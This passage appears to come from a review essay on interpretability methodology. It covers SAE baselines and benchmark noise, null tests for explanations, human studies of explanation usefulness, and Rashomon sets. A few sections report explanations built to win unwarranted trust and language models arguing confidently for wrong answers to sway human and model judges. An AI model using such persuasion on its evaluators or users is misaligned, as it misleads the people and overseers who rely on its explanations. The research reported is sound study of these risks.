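| Fully trained | Nothing | Everything | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
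| Frozen decoder | Feature directions | When and how strongly each feature is active | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Feature directions, to within a cosine of 0.8 | Activations, and limited changes of direction | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | The input pattern each feature responds to | Activation thresholds and feature directions | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Sparse probing picks the single feature that best separates, say, positive from negative reviews, and measures how accurately that feature classifies new ones. Causal editing copies some feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still associating it with French. The score averages how well the change succeeds and how well other facts are preserved.

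On auto-interpretability, the trained SAE scored 0.90 and the best baseline about 0.87. Korznikov and colleagues conclude from these near-ties that current metrics are not enough to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the metrics rather than of SAEs. But the near-ties come from different baselines, the frozen decoder on probing and the soft-frozen decoder on editing, and neither matched the trained SAE on everything.

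The baselines are also only partly random. Both decoder baselines learn their encoders, and auto-interpretability scores depend only on the encoder. Their high scores therefore show that a legible feature can have an arbitrary direction, but not that random features are legible. The frozen encoder is the relevant baseline for that question, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. Even these features respond to the activations of a trained network, which may already group related text.

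Training can also move the soft-frozen decoder's directions toward true features. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction has essentially no chance of starting within a cosine of 0.8 of any given true feature. But a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point r can have the form 0.8r + 0.6u, where training chooses u, a unit vector perpendicular to r. It can therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with any feature, whereas the best of 73,728 random directions would reach about 0.1. Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduces the coefficient of u to 0.31, yet the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. Editing evidently doesn't require accurate directions, which supports Korznikov and colleagues' criticism of the metric.

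An edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5, because it fails completely on the target fact and preserves every other fact. The trained SAE scored 0.22 above that level, and the frozen decoder only 0.05 above it. On the two other layers tested, one in Gemma and one in Llama-3-8B, even trained SAEs scored just 0.51 to 0.53. The baselines came close to those scores, but this means little because hardly any editing took place.

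### Which scores can support a comparison

A gap of 0.03 matters only if the score is precise enough to measure it. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited SAEBench, the main collection of SAE tests, by scoring the same SAE five times with different random seeds. Based on these scores, a difference between two single runs is unlikely to be noise if it is at least 0.004 for causal editing, 0.016 for auto-interpretability with 1,000 features, or 0.035 for probing with one feature.

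By this standard, two of the three near-ties are too close to call. The probing gap of 0.03 is below the threshold. The auto-interpretability gap is above it, but Korznikov and colleagues scored only 200 features in a single run. With 200 features, the scores in Chanin's tests varied about three times as much, which would raise the threshold to around 0.04. Retraining the SAE adds more variation than rescoring it. Across three training seeds, the trained SAE's editing score had a standard deviation of 0.05, far more than the gap of 0.01. The near-ties are therefore compatible with either no advantage or a modest one for trained SAEs. In the full set of comparisons, across more layers and models, trained SAEs did significantly better on probing in 21 of 30 cases and on editing in 20 of 30.

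Chanin also scored two deliberately damaged SAEs. One kept its trained encoder but had shuffled feature directions. The other had random weights, with a threshold set to keep the usual number of features active.

| SAE | Sparse probing (five features) | Auto-interpretability | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Directions shuffled | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

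Shuffling the directions made no difference to auto-interpretability or probing, which confirms that neither depends on the decoder. Both scores can reveal a random encoder, but only with a null for comparison, since 0.744 might otherwise pass for a weak but useful SAE. Editing fell in both cases. (It fell below 0.5 probably because a scrambled reconstruction also disturbs the facts that should stay the same.)

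A score can be sensitive to damage and still be unreliable. Two other tests in the collection, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, fell to about zero for both damaged SAEs. But on artificial data, a dictionary made of the true features scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on spurious correlation removal, and scores on versions of both tests declined as SAEs trained for longer. Chanin recommends against using either. The most reliable test was a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five. Ordinary sparse probing also tracked the recovery of true features reasonably well on artificial data. No one can check auto-interpretability this way, because the artificial data contain no text to describe.

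A more demanding test compares what features do. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed a feature from an image model, and separately removed its closest match from an SAE trained with another seed. If the two removals change the model's output by δ and δ′, the error is

ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

and a pair passes if ε is at most 0.25. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. No pair passed when the second SAE had random directions.

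That null was almost impossible to pass, though. If two features have a cosine of c, the error at the layer where the researcher removes them is at least 1 − c², so a pair needs a cosine of about 0.87 to pass there. Random directions in a layer of this size rarely exceed 0.15. Li also ran a check whose result was less determined by its design. It kept each feature's direction but replaced its activation pattern with another feature's, and again no pair passed. Sharing a direction was therefore not enough to pass, which makes the passes between trained SAEs better evidence that the features match.

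### Explanations as statistical estimates

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because the analyses tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem and that researchers should treat an explanation as an estimate from limited data and test it against explicit alternatives.

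The proposal defines an interpretability task by three choices: a distribution μ of questions about the network, a set of admissible explanations, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. A question might be what the network would output if someone set a certain unit to zero. The risk of an explanation e is its average error,

L(e) = average over questions q from μ of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

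When interchange-intervention accuracy is the measure, each question is a swap and the risk is one minus the accuracy. The task is identifiable if exactly one admissible explanation has the lowest risk, counting explanations that differ only by symmetries accepted in advance as the same.

To test an explanation, the researcher applies the same method to B null networks and computes

p = (1 + number of null networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

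With 100 null networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. The nulls can be networks with all or only some blocks randomized, partly trained versions, or the same network with shuffled labels or rotated activations. Some nulls are useless for some methods. For example, rotated activations are no test of a linear probe, because it is equally accurate after any rotation.

The paper applies this test to linear probes. In BERT, an older language model, probes on every layer predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance, but no layer did significantly better than 100 random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random versions significantly. The other layers can still carry the information, because much of it is available from the words themselves and survives random layers. The comparison isolates what training added. In a third experiment,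 probes predicted the coordinates of places from their names in Pythia-160M. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. Random blocks reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, and the later trained layers did significantly better than the random ones.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to report the task, the remaining error, the uncertainty and the nulls they used. Reporting these would not stop someone from choosing a task that favours a preferred explanation, but readers could see the choice.

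### Explanations that all beat the null

A null comparison can show that an explanation depends on something the network learned, but it cannot rule out other explanations that do equally well. In a small example from the same paper, a network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two units A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1, so the output always equals X. Either unit alone still gives the right output when the other is set to zero, so the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all have zero error. If none of 100 random networks produces a perfect circuit, all three explanations get the same p-value of about 0.01.

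Preferring the smallest circuit leaves {A} and {B} tied. Exchanging the two units leaves the network unchanged, so no rule that treats them alike can choose between them. Further tests help in this case. If we set A to 1, the network always outputs 1, but the circuit {B} still predicts X. Only {A, B} predicts the output correctly in every such test.

Testing more random networks would not have settled this, because it would only have made the comparison with the null more precise. The two dictionaries for the months, which reconstruct every month exactly but share no axis, would both beat a random dictionary. The two algorithms that Sutter, Minder and colleagues fitted to one trained network with nonlinear alignment maps would both beat the random baseline too, if neither fitted random networks. To tell such rival explanations apart, researchers need an intervention for which the explanations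 imply different results. They don't know in advance which intervention will do this in a large network, because redundant pathways may operate only in some contexts.

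## Studies of whether readable explanations inform people and help them act

Even if no known intervention can distinguish two explanations, one may be more useful to a reader. To test whether the more readable one is more useful, researchers could write several equivalent descriptions of one network, for example by rotating its residual stream, and ask one group of people to pick the description they found easiest to read. Other people would each receive either that description or a randomly drawn one. They would use it to predict the network's output on new inputs, find a fault that the researchers had planted, or change one behaviour without disturbing the rest. If people with the chosen description did better, readability would have helped them.

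No one seems to have published such an experiment on a neural network. The closest studies each leave out at least one part of it, and most explain models small enough for a person to read in full.

*Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (2018) describes an attempt to optimize models for readability by having people judge them during the search. On several datasets, which model counted as the most interpretable depended on which reasonable substitute for human judgement was used. In pilot studies, crowdworkers' responses also varied too much for the method to be affordable. The paper recommends running such studies with the people who will use the model.

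### One model in two forms

Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman, in *What do we even know about interpretability?*, came close to the direct test with a model much simpler than a neural network. They showed people the same model either as a rule in disjunctive normal form (a list of combinations of conditions, met when any one combination holds) or as a score function, which adds up points.

Suppose a model approves a loan if the applicant meets at least two of three conditions: a steady job, savings, and no missed payments. The disjunctive form lists the three pairs of conditions that lead to approval. The score function gives one point for each condition and approves the loan at two or more points. Both give the same decision for every applicant.

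People relied more on the score function, but their errors with it were more serious. When the researchers gave the score function non-integer coefficients, people behaved much as they did with the disjunctive form. In the loan example, weights of 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 with a threshold of 2 would give the same decisions, but the model would look more complicated.

Since the model was identical, its form must have caused the difference. The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so we can't tell how much they would matter in practice. *On Interpretability and Overreliance* (2024), by the same researchers, reports that people can rely on interpretable models more than the available information justifies. The amount of overreliance varied between models that the researchers considered equally interpretable.

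*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four larger experiments, in which a total of 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and square footage) or eight, and participants saw either its coefficients or only its predictions. The two models' rounded predictions agreed on all but one of the apartments, so participants could barely tell the models apart by their outputs.

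In the first two experiments, people who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. This is good evidence that a simple description can inform its readers. But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model, even though they would have done better on average by copying the two-feature model's predictions.

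Seeing the coefficients also made some mistakes harder to correct. The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models overpriced it because they added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the coefficients moved their estimates further toward the model's price than people who could not.

Two later experiments suggest that the coefficients had distracted people. When participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, those who then saw the coefficients corrected the model's mistake better than in the earlier experiments. When the researchers added a note that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients almost disappeared. A description can therefore help people predict a model's usual behaviour and still make them more likely to miss its errors, so researchers have to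 test prediction and error detection separately.

Explanations don't always have this effect. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. It argues that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the benefit, and it found conditions in which explanations reduced overreliance. If people do weigh effort this way, readability is valuable when it makes an explanation easy to check. A person can check a route through a maze by tracing it to the exit, but usually can't check the description of an SAE feature without running an experiment.

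### Explanations chosen for their appeal

Unlike the researchers in these studies, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, deliberately selected an explanation because readers would like it. They built a classifier that used race, gender and other features to decide whether a defendant was too risky to release on bail. They then searched for a set of rules that imitated its decisions. They excluded race and gender from the rules and gave higher scores to rules that included features users would want to see, such as earlier jail terms.

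These explanations can match the classifier's decisions because other features can stand in for the forbidden ones. If all the renters in the data belonged to one racial group and everyone else to another, a rule about renting would sort people exactly as a rule about race would. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can mislead this way even with perfect fidelity. In their study, experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times as likely to trust the classifier if they saw the misleading explanation instead of the classifier's own rules.

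This is persuasion in Herman's sense, except that it need not reduce measured fidelity. (Herman withdrew the position paper in 2019, citing dissatisfaction with its writing and presentation.) However, the study measured trust, and the experts did not have to predict or correct anything.

The deception also depends on the explanation matching the classifier on only a limited set of data. Changing only a defendant's race could change the classifier's decision but not the explanation's. An exact reparameterization matches the network on every input, so it can't hide a dependence on race in this way, though it could make one harder to notice. Circuits and feature dictionaries are more prone to this problem because researchers usually test them on a sample of inputs.

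### Satisfaction, trust and performance

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested whether people can tell which explanations have helped them. If they can, researchers could evaluate explanations by asking the people who receive them. In the study, 189 people chose the ages at which fictional Americans should claim their public pensions. An online calculator supplied the right answers. During practice, one group received useful explanations, such as that a person with a long lifespan should file later to get larger monthly payments. A second group received empty explanations, such as that filing at 70 would bring the most benefits. A third group received none.

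All three groups then took a test without help:

| Explanations during practice | Average error in the test (years) |
|---|---|
| Useful | 2.52 |
| Empty | 3.05 |
| None | 2.87 |

Participants who received useful explanations made significantly smaller errors than those who received empty ones. They also earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy than participants who received no explanation, though the difference in errors between these two groups was not quite significant (p = 0.07). Yet the groups with useful and empty explanations were about equally satisfied with the AI agent that gave the explanations.

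This is less surprising given that two of the three statements about satisfaction concerned whether people had enjoyed the agent or working with it. People rated the useful explanations slightly higher on statements about whether the explanations had helped, but the study was too small to show whether the difference was real. People who gave higher helpfulness ratings also tended to have lower test error (r = −0.32), but Shymanski and colleagues point out that people may think better of an explanation when they have done well.

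Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, used explanations derived from a neural network's activations. Eighty people wrote instructions for an emotional-support chatbot based on a small Llama model. To measure a trait such as empathy, the researchers averaged the model's activations when its instructions called for empathy and subtracted the average when they called for the opposite. The difference gave a direction, and they measured how far the activations for a participant's instructions pointed along it. Rotating the residual stream would not change this measurement, so it did not depend on choosing a readable basis.

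About half of the participants saw the trait scores as a chart before they talked to the chatbot. They rated the chart 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness and trusted the chatbot more than the other participants (5.60 versus 5.13). But they felt no better able to predict unintended behaviour than the others, revised their instructions about as often, and ended up with similar chatbots.

The evidence that the chart affected trust is weak. The difference in trust was the only significant result among ten comparisons of questionnaire answers (p = 0.042), and the change in trust over the session did not differ between the groups. The null results don't rule out that the chart was moderately useful, because with about 40 people per group, the study would often miss an effect smaller than 0.6 standard deviations.

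Karny and colleagues did not test whether people predicted the chatbot's behaviour more accurately after seeing the chart. Before seeing it, participants misjudged 11 of 15 traits, but the study measured this against the chart's own scores, so someone who correctly predicted the chatbot's behaviour could have been counted as wrong. This matters most for the tendency to make things up, because when the researchers wrote test instructions calling for five different levels of this trait, the levels explained only 34% of the variation in its score.

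### Legible dictionaries and steering

Usefulness is easier to measure at scale without human readers. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs with more legible features are better for steering (changing a model's output by adding a feature's direction to its activations). They trained 90 SAEs across three language models, five types of SAE and six levels of sparsity.

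They measured legibility with the usual auto-interpretability score. To measure steering, they strengthened a feature while the model responded to an instruction. A language model then gave the response three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the feature's concept, following the instruction, and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a feature scores poorly if strengthening it puts the concept in every sentence but makes the response incoherent.

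The rank correlation between the SAEs' legibility and their usefulness for steering was 0.298, which means that in a random pair of the SAEs, the more legible one is also better for steering about 65% of the time. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 features active at a time, but slightly negative among those with 520 or more. When Wang and colleagues compared only SAEs of similar sparsity, the correlation averaged 0.17, with a confidence interval that included zero. Some of the overall correlation may therefore exist because sparser SAEs tend to do better on both measures.

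We should expect a weak correlation, because steering depends on the direction a feature adds, which the auto-interpretability score doesn't measure. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) also cites earlier findings that the effect of steering can vary with the prompt and is sometimes the opposite of what was intended.

Wang and colleagues then kept only the features that most changed the model's confidence about the next word. This at least doubled the average steering score on each model, for example from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B. They report that the correlation with legibility vanished after this selection, but the near-zero figure (−0.07) is the correlation between legibility and the percentage improvement in steering, not the steering score itself.

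The result shows that more legible SAEs did not gain proportionally more from selection, but legibility could still matter among the features that steer best. Suppose selection raises one SAE's steering score from 0.1 to 0.2 and a more legible SAE's from 0.2 to 0.4. Both improve by 100%, so legibility is uncorrelated with improvement, yet the more legible SAE still steers twice as well.

Steering is also only one use for a feature. A feature that is active on forged invoices could help someone monitor a model even if strengthening it did nothing useful. No one in this study tried to use an SAE to predict a model's behavior or debug it.

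We also can't infer from a correlation across dictionaries what happens when researchers optimize for legibility. If legibility and steering scores were jointly normal, with the correlation that Wang and colleagues found, the most legible of 30 SAEs would have an expected steering score about 0.9 standard deviations above average, compared with 2.0 if we selected for steering directly. Selecting for legibility would then be better than choosing at random but a poor substitute for selecting for steering.

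This calculation assumes that the correlation holds for the highest legibility scores. No one had selected or trained these 90 SAEs to be legible. A search that pushed the score higher might find features that are easy to describe for reasons unrelated to steering, such as being active on a single word. To test this, researchers would have to optimize SAEs for legibility to different levels and measure steering at each level.

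### Explanations that persuade judges

In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024), Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues had language models argue for wrong answers to common-sense questions. Crowdworkers rated how convincing each answer was, from 1 to 5, before and after reading the explanation. The average rating rose from 2.96 to 3.53 with GPT-4's explanations, but by only 0.06 and 0.10 with those from two other models.

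Three language models then did the same task as judges. On the common-sense questions, Vicuna's average rating rose from 1.64 to 3.01 and WizardLM's from 3.35 to 3.70, while Mixtral's hardly changed. But the published averages for each judge are identical whichever model wrote the explanations. Either the content of the explanations had little effect on the ratings, or the table contains an error. The judges' ratings also did not correlate significantly with people's ratings on individual questions. These results show that explanations can sway some model judges, but they don't reliably measure how much.

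Ajwani and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo look for persuasive tactics. It found selective facts or evidence in over 60% of the explanations for common-sense questions, and exaggerated confidence in 38% to 65%, depending on the model that wrote them. The researchers had asked for this confidence by prompting the models to argue that the answer was "definitely correct" and not to admit that other options were possible. They did not compare confident explanations with cautious ones, so we can't tell whether these tactics caused the higher ratings. All of the models are from 2024 or earlier, and current judges may respond differently.

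The danger depends on the judge's task. Auto-interpretability scoring compares the judge's predictions with recorded activations, so a confident tone does not raise the score if the predictions are wrong. A judge that rates whether an explanation seems plausible or complete has no such record to check it against, so a selective account could still get a high rating.

### Usefulness without uniqueness

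Someone who chooses a description because it is readable could reply that it doesn't have to be the only correct one, as long as it helps people act. Wu, Geiger and colleagues took a similar position when they judged algorithms by how well a researcher could use them to control a network.

The addition network supports part of this reply. To make it ignore x₂, an engineer using the original description only has to set the second output weight to zero. In the description rotated by 45 degrees, both output weights have to change, from (1.41, 0) to (0.71, −0.71). To double the sum instead, the engineer has to change one weight in the rotated description and two in the original. Each description is better for one of the jobs, and the existence of the other does no harm. But the rotated description, which looks simpler because it uses only one feature, is worse for the first job, so a general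 preference for readable descriptions would not have helped the engineer choose.

The reply is less convincing when rival descriptions would lead people to act differently. In Mahale's experiment, equally defensible settings placed the same GPT-2 behaviour in either the early layers or the late ones. An engineer who wanted to remove that behaviour would edit different parts of the model depending on which account they had read. Having two accounts doesn't matter if both edits work, but if only one does, the engineer learns something they could not see from the original tests. They have to try both edits to find out, though, and would have little reason to do so after seeing only the more readable account.

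## Audits of published claims and proposals for reporting several explanations

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two groups that explained the same mechanism in a neural network and reached contradictory conclusions, though both papers passed peer review. A third group later found that each was partly right, but that their methods were too different for a direct comparison. Readers could see the contradiction because both groups had published. When only one group studies a network, readers depend on that group to report other explanations that would also fit the evidence.

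### What published papers disclose

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) checked whether papers state the conditions under which their evidence supports a causal claim. One such condition is that swapping activations does not turn on a dormant pathway, which happened in Makelov and colleagues' toy network.

Lin and Liu examined ten papers on circuits, SAEs, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on the assumptions its causal claims depend on, although six discussed some of them. Five papers treated a good score on a test such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating those assumptions, and three did so in part. The other two, which distinguished the score from the causal claim, were both critiques of existing methods. Lin and Liu chose the papers to cover the main methods, and one person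 coded all ten, so the counts can't be used to estimate how common these omissions are.

Two people independently coded a larger sample of 30 papers, but they saw only the title, the abstract and basic details such as the venue. Neither recorded a dedicated section on assumptions in any paper. Lin and Liu regard this as their most robust finding because every coder agreed on it. But an abstract rarely reveals whether the main text has such a section, so the two coders would probably have agreed on zero even if some papers had one. The sample of ten papers is better evidence of how often papers include such a section.

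The two coders often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions. They gave the same label to 57% of papers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 42% agreement. Lin and Liu take the disagreement as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly. Unclear coding instructions, or too little text to judge from, could also have caused it. Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers as substituting a test score for an assumption, depending on how they resolved the disagreements.

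They propose that anyone who makes a causal claim about a network should:

1. say in the abstract that the claim is causal;
2. name the strategy that supports it;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each;
4. for each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusion changes without it, or say what finding would count against it; and
5. discuss how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

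For the original paper on the Mary and John task, the list would include the assumption that the circuit contains every pathway for the task. If the paper had stated this assumption, the nearly disjoint circuits found in later searches would have been evidence against it.

However, the rule covers only the link between one explanation and its evidence. A researcher could follow all five steps and still publish the most readable of 100 circuits without mentioning the other 99.

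### Reporting a set of answers

*Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (McCormick, 2026) discusses scientists who infer mechanisms from data. It defines a question as identified if the answer is the same under every mechanism compatible with the data and the stated assumptions.

The main example is Mendel's peas. When hybrid plants with round yellow seeds fertilize each other, the offspring are round yellow, round green, wrinkled yellow and wrinkled green in the ratio 9:3:3:1. Mendel's rules of inheritance predict this, but so does a model in which each seed's traits come from two weighted coin flips, regardless of its parents. One coin gives round and the other gives yellow, each three quarters of the time. More data from the same cross would never separate the two models, but crossing the hybrids with wrinkled green plants does. Among 1,200 offspring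 of that cross, Mendel's rules predict 300 of each type, while the coin model still predicts 675, 225, 225 and 75.

McCormick proves that if two mechanisms produce the same data but a question has a different answer under each, any method that gives a single answer must be wrong at least half the time under one of them. The data look the same in both cases, so whichever mechanism is true, the method gives the first mechanism's answer with some probability p and the second's with probability at most 1 − p, and these probabilities can't both be more than a half.

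McCormick uses the term "narrative collapse" for turning a set of compatible mechanisms into one account that readers take as settled. People do this too, but language models make it fast and fluent. McCormick acknowledges that no one has established how often current systems do it. A list of possible causes is no better than a single account unless readers can tell which causes are incompatible and what evidence would decide between them.

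Three practices are meant to prevent it. A mechanism card lists the assumptions about the mechanism and about how the data reflect it, what those assumptions settle, and at least one finding that would refute the explanation. A multiplicity statement gives the range of compatible answers and the conclusions that hold for all of them. Discriminating tests use cases where the rival mechanisms predict different results, as the second pea cross does.

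McCormick also treats a preference for simplicity as an assumption. A researcher who chooses the simplest mechanism should state how they measured simplicity and which alternatives remain without that preference. A researcher who chooses a description because it is easy to read should do the same. For example, someone who publishes the 45-degree description of the addition network could add that they chose it because it uses one feature, and that every other rotation fits equally well.

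### What carries over to neural networks

Networks are much easier to experiment on than peas or patients. Researchers can record every activation, set it to any value, and repeat the run as often as they like. Tests that distinguish between explanations therefore take little effort, and researchers have less excuse for skipping them. In the small network that copies its input into units A and B, setting A to 1 was enough to rule out the circuit that contained only B.

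Interventions that take little compute don't help to choose between exact reparameterizations, such as the two versions of the addition network. Similarly, McCormick proves that if a change in the measurements can offset a change in a hidden cause's scale, only properties unaffected by the rescaling are identified.

Researchers also cannot try every intervention. GPT-2 small has 156 attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and switching each on or off gives about 10⁴⁷ combinations, so researchers have to choose a few. An intervention may also put the network in a state that no input would produce.

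Narrative collapse applies to SAE features in almost the same way, since each feature usually gets a single description. A multiplicity statement could give the feature's reappearance rate next to that description.

### Rashomon sets and multiverse analysis

Statisticians have reported sets of good answers for some time. Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, define a Rashomon set as

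R = {h : M(h) ≥ M(h₀) − ε}

where M measures performance, h₀ is the best model and ε is a tolerance. If the best model is 90% accurate and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every candidate that is at least 89% accurate.

Such a set is commonly summarized by its ambiguity and its discrepancy. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one member disagrees with the best model. Discrepancy is the largest share of cases on which any single member disagrees with the best model. If three alternative models each change the decision for five of 100 loan applicants, and the three groups don't overlap, the ambiguity is 15% and the discrepancy is 5%.

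Woźnica and colleagues add a measure of how easily an analyst could choose a model for its explanation. They find the feature that appears most often in the models' top k, and subtract the share of models where it appears from 1. If that feature is in the top three for 40% of models, the score is 0.6. Across 28 datasets, models built by the automated tool H2O had higher scores than those built by another automated tool, AutoGluon. A score of zero means only that every model has the same feature somewhere in its top k. Woźnica and colleagues interpret it as leaving no room for manipulation, but if every good model ranks income in its top three, an analyst may still be able to choose one that ranks race there too, or one that doesn't.

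Other methods report how important each variable is across the whole set of good models. The survey of these methods in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2026) distinguishes those that give each variable's range of importance from those that record the importance of all variables together for each model. The difference matters when variables can replace each other. If half of the good models use only income and the other half use only credit history, each variable's range runs from useless to essential, but the ranges alone don't show that no model uses both. A stricter method keeps only the statements on which every good model agrees.

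Multiverse analysis, which comes from psychology, varies the analysis instead of the model. Researchers list the defensible options at each step, run every combination, and report all the results. A specification curve displays the results in order and marks which options produced each one. Mahale used this design in the GPT-2 small study described earlier. Mahale also proposes letting a company file a statement with a regulator only if a large enough share of the combinations supports it. The most common statement had support from 41.1% of the combinations, but even Mahale's loosest standard required 80%. Fixing the evaluation metric, the most influential choice, reduced disagreement between pairs of combinations only from 73.2% to 59.4%.

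Under a rule like this, each combination counts as a vote, so the person who lists the options decides how many votes each one gets. Mahale gave four metrics equal numbers of combinations, but the rule for choosing a circuit's size then rejected 0.3% of the combinations for one metric and 78% for another, which left the first metric with 52% of the votes. A company could also add votes for its preferred statement by listing near-copies of a setting that supports it. Registering the options before the main study, as Mahale did, prevents later changes but doesn't prevent the original list from being slanted.

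### How averaging can hide disagreement

Researchers often average explanations instead of reporting the set. Suppose one model gives three genes the weights (1, 0.6, 0) and another gives them (0, 0.6, 1). The average is (0.5, 0.6, 0.5), so the second gene ranks first, although it ranks second in both models.

Bensmail studied this problem with 10,000 logistic regression models that distinguish tumours from normal tissue. There was one model for each combination of 100 divisions of the patients into training and test sets and 100 strengths of the penalty on large weights. Strongly and weakly penalized models differed in accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points but ranked different genes highest. The gene HMGCS2 was in the top 50 for strongly penalized models in 73 of the 100 divisions, and never in the top 50 for weakly penalized ones.

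Bensmail then simulated researchers who each fit models over a grid of ten values of C, average the explanations, and report the top 50 genes. Eleven genes were reliably important only in the most strongly penalized models, and four only in the weakly penalized ones. How many of these the researchers reported depended on where they had centred the grid:

| Centre of the grid (C) | Strong-penalty genes reported | Weak-penalty genes reported |
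|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 86% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 43% | 59% |
| 1 | 19% | 100% |
| 10 | 16% | 100% |

None of 50 simulated researchers who used a conventional grid from 0.01 to 10 reported HMGCS2. In 43 cases, the reported list combined genes from both ends more fully than any of the models the researcher had averaged. The researchers had checked the accuracy of every model, but in these cases they reported an explanation that none of the models had.

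Bensmail concludes that the explanations change gradually with C, so reporting two distinct explanations would have been as misleading as reporting the average. The explanation method LIME split the models into two groups for every division of the patients, but another method, SHAP, gave between two and six groups.

Averaging worked even less well in a reconstruction of a published study that predicted which tumours resist radiation. Bensmail refitted the model on 20 resamples of the patients and averaged the results into a list of 50 genes. The most similar refit had only 23 of those genes in its own top 50, and no gene on the list was in the top 50 of all 20 refits. Bensmail recommends reporting how many genes the averaged list shares with the closest single model. Keeping only genes that recur in most models only partly solves the problem. In the tumour data, a 70% threshold kept 24 genes,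 which all appeared together in one model, but excluded all 11 strong-penalty genes.

The lists describe different models, so each may be right about its own model. Averaging descriptions of a single network carries a similar risk. In the example of the months, averaging the January direction from one dictionary with its nearest neighbour in the other gives a direction at 22.5 degrees, which neither dictionary contains. Gerasimov and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the pooled dictionary itself.

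Circuit searches also take averages, usually over prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that the importance of an edge in GPT-2 small varied widely between prompts for the same task, even when they computed it without approximation. An edge that is essential on half the prompts and irrelevant on the rest can have the same average importance as one that matters moderately on all of them. Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the search on resampled sets of prompts and routinely reporting how much the circuits differ.

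### A specimen report for a circuit claim

Mahale published enough detail to fill in a report for a real claim. Suppose a researcher relies on the most common result to say that GPT-2 small completes the Mary and John sentences mainly in its early layers.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Methods searched | Six search objectives (a seventh crashed), seven ways to remove edges, up to four kinds of corrupted prompt, four metrics, three size thresholds, two prompt styles |
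| Seeds | Five, each selecting different prompts |
| Candidates | 15,840 combinations; 7,561 gave a usable circuit, of which 3,218 were distinct |
| Selection rule | Most common location, using a fixed rule to turn circuits into statements |
| Tests passed | A size threshold based on the chosen metric; accuracy rose with size from 51% to 95% |
| Overlap | Median IoU of 4% between two circuits |
| Locations found | Early layers 47.9%, late layers 43.6%, middle layers 8.5% |
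| True of all candidates | No statement about location |
| Null score | At equal size, pairs of circuits disagreed about location 27.1% of the time, and pairs of random circuits 38.2% |

The list of methods doesn't need to include rotations of the residual stream, because they don't change the connections between heads and feed-forward blocks. The list would need to include them for a claim about a single coordinate of the stream.

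The locations alone are enough to reject the original claim, since early layers were only slightly ahead of late ones. The circuits from the searches agreed more often than the random circuits behind the null score, so the searches did find something about the network.

The entry on tests gives reasons to doubt the disagreement itself. Circuits with an accuracy of 51% are hardly better than guessing between the two names, so they are poor explanations wherever they place the behaviour. Ten-edge circuits, the smallest in the study, make up a third of the candidates. All the circuits with 5,000 edges led to the same statement, as did all those with 10,000, but random circuits of those sizes agreed with one another just as consistently. To measure explanation multiplicity properly, the researcher should set a minimum accuracy, leave out sizes at which random circuits all agree, and count again.

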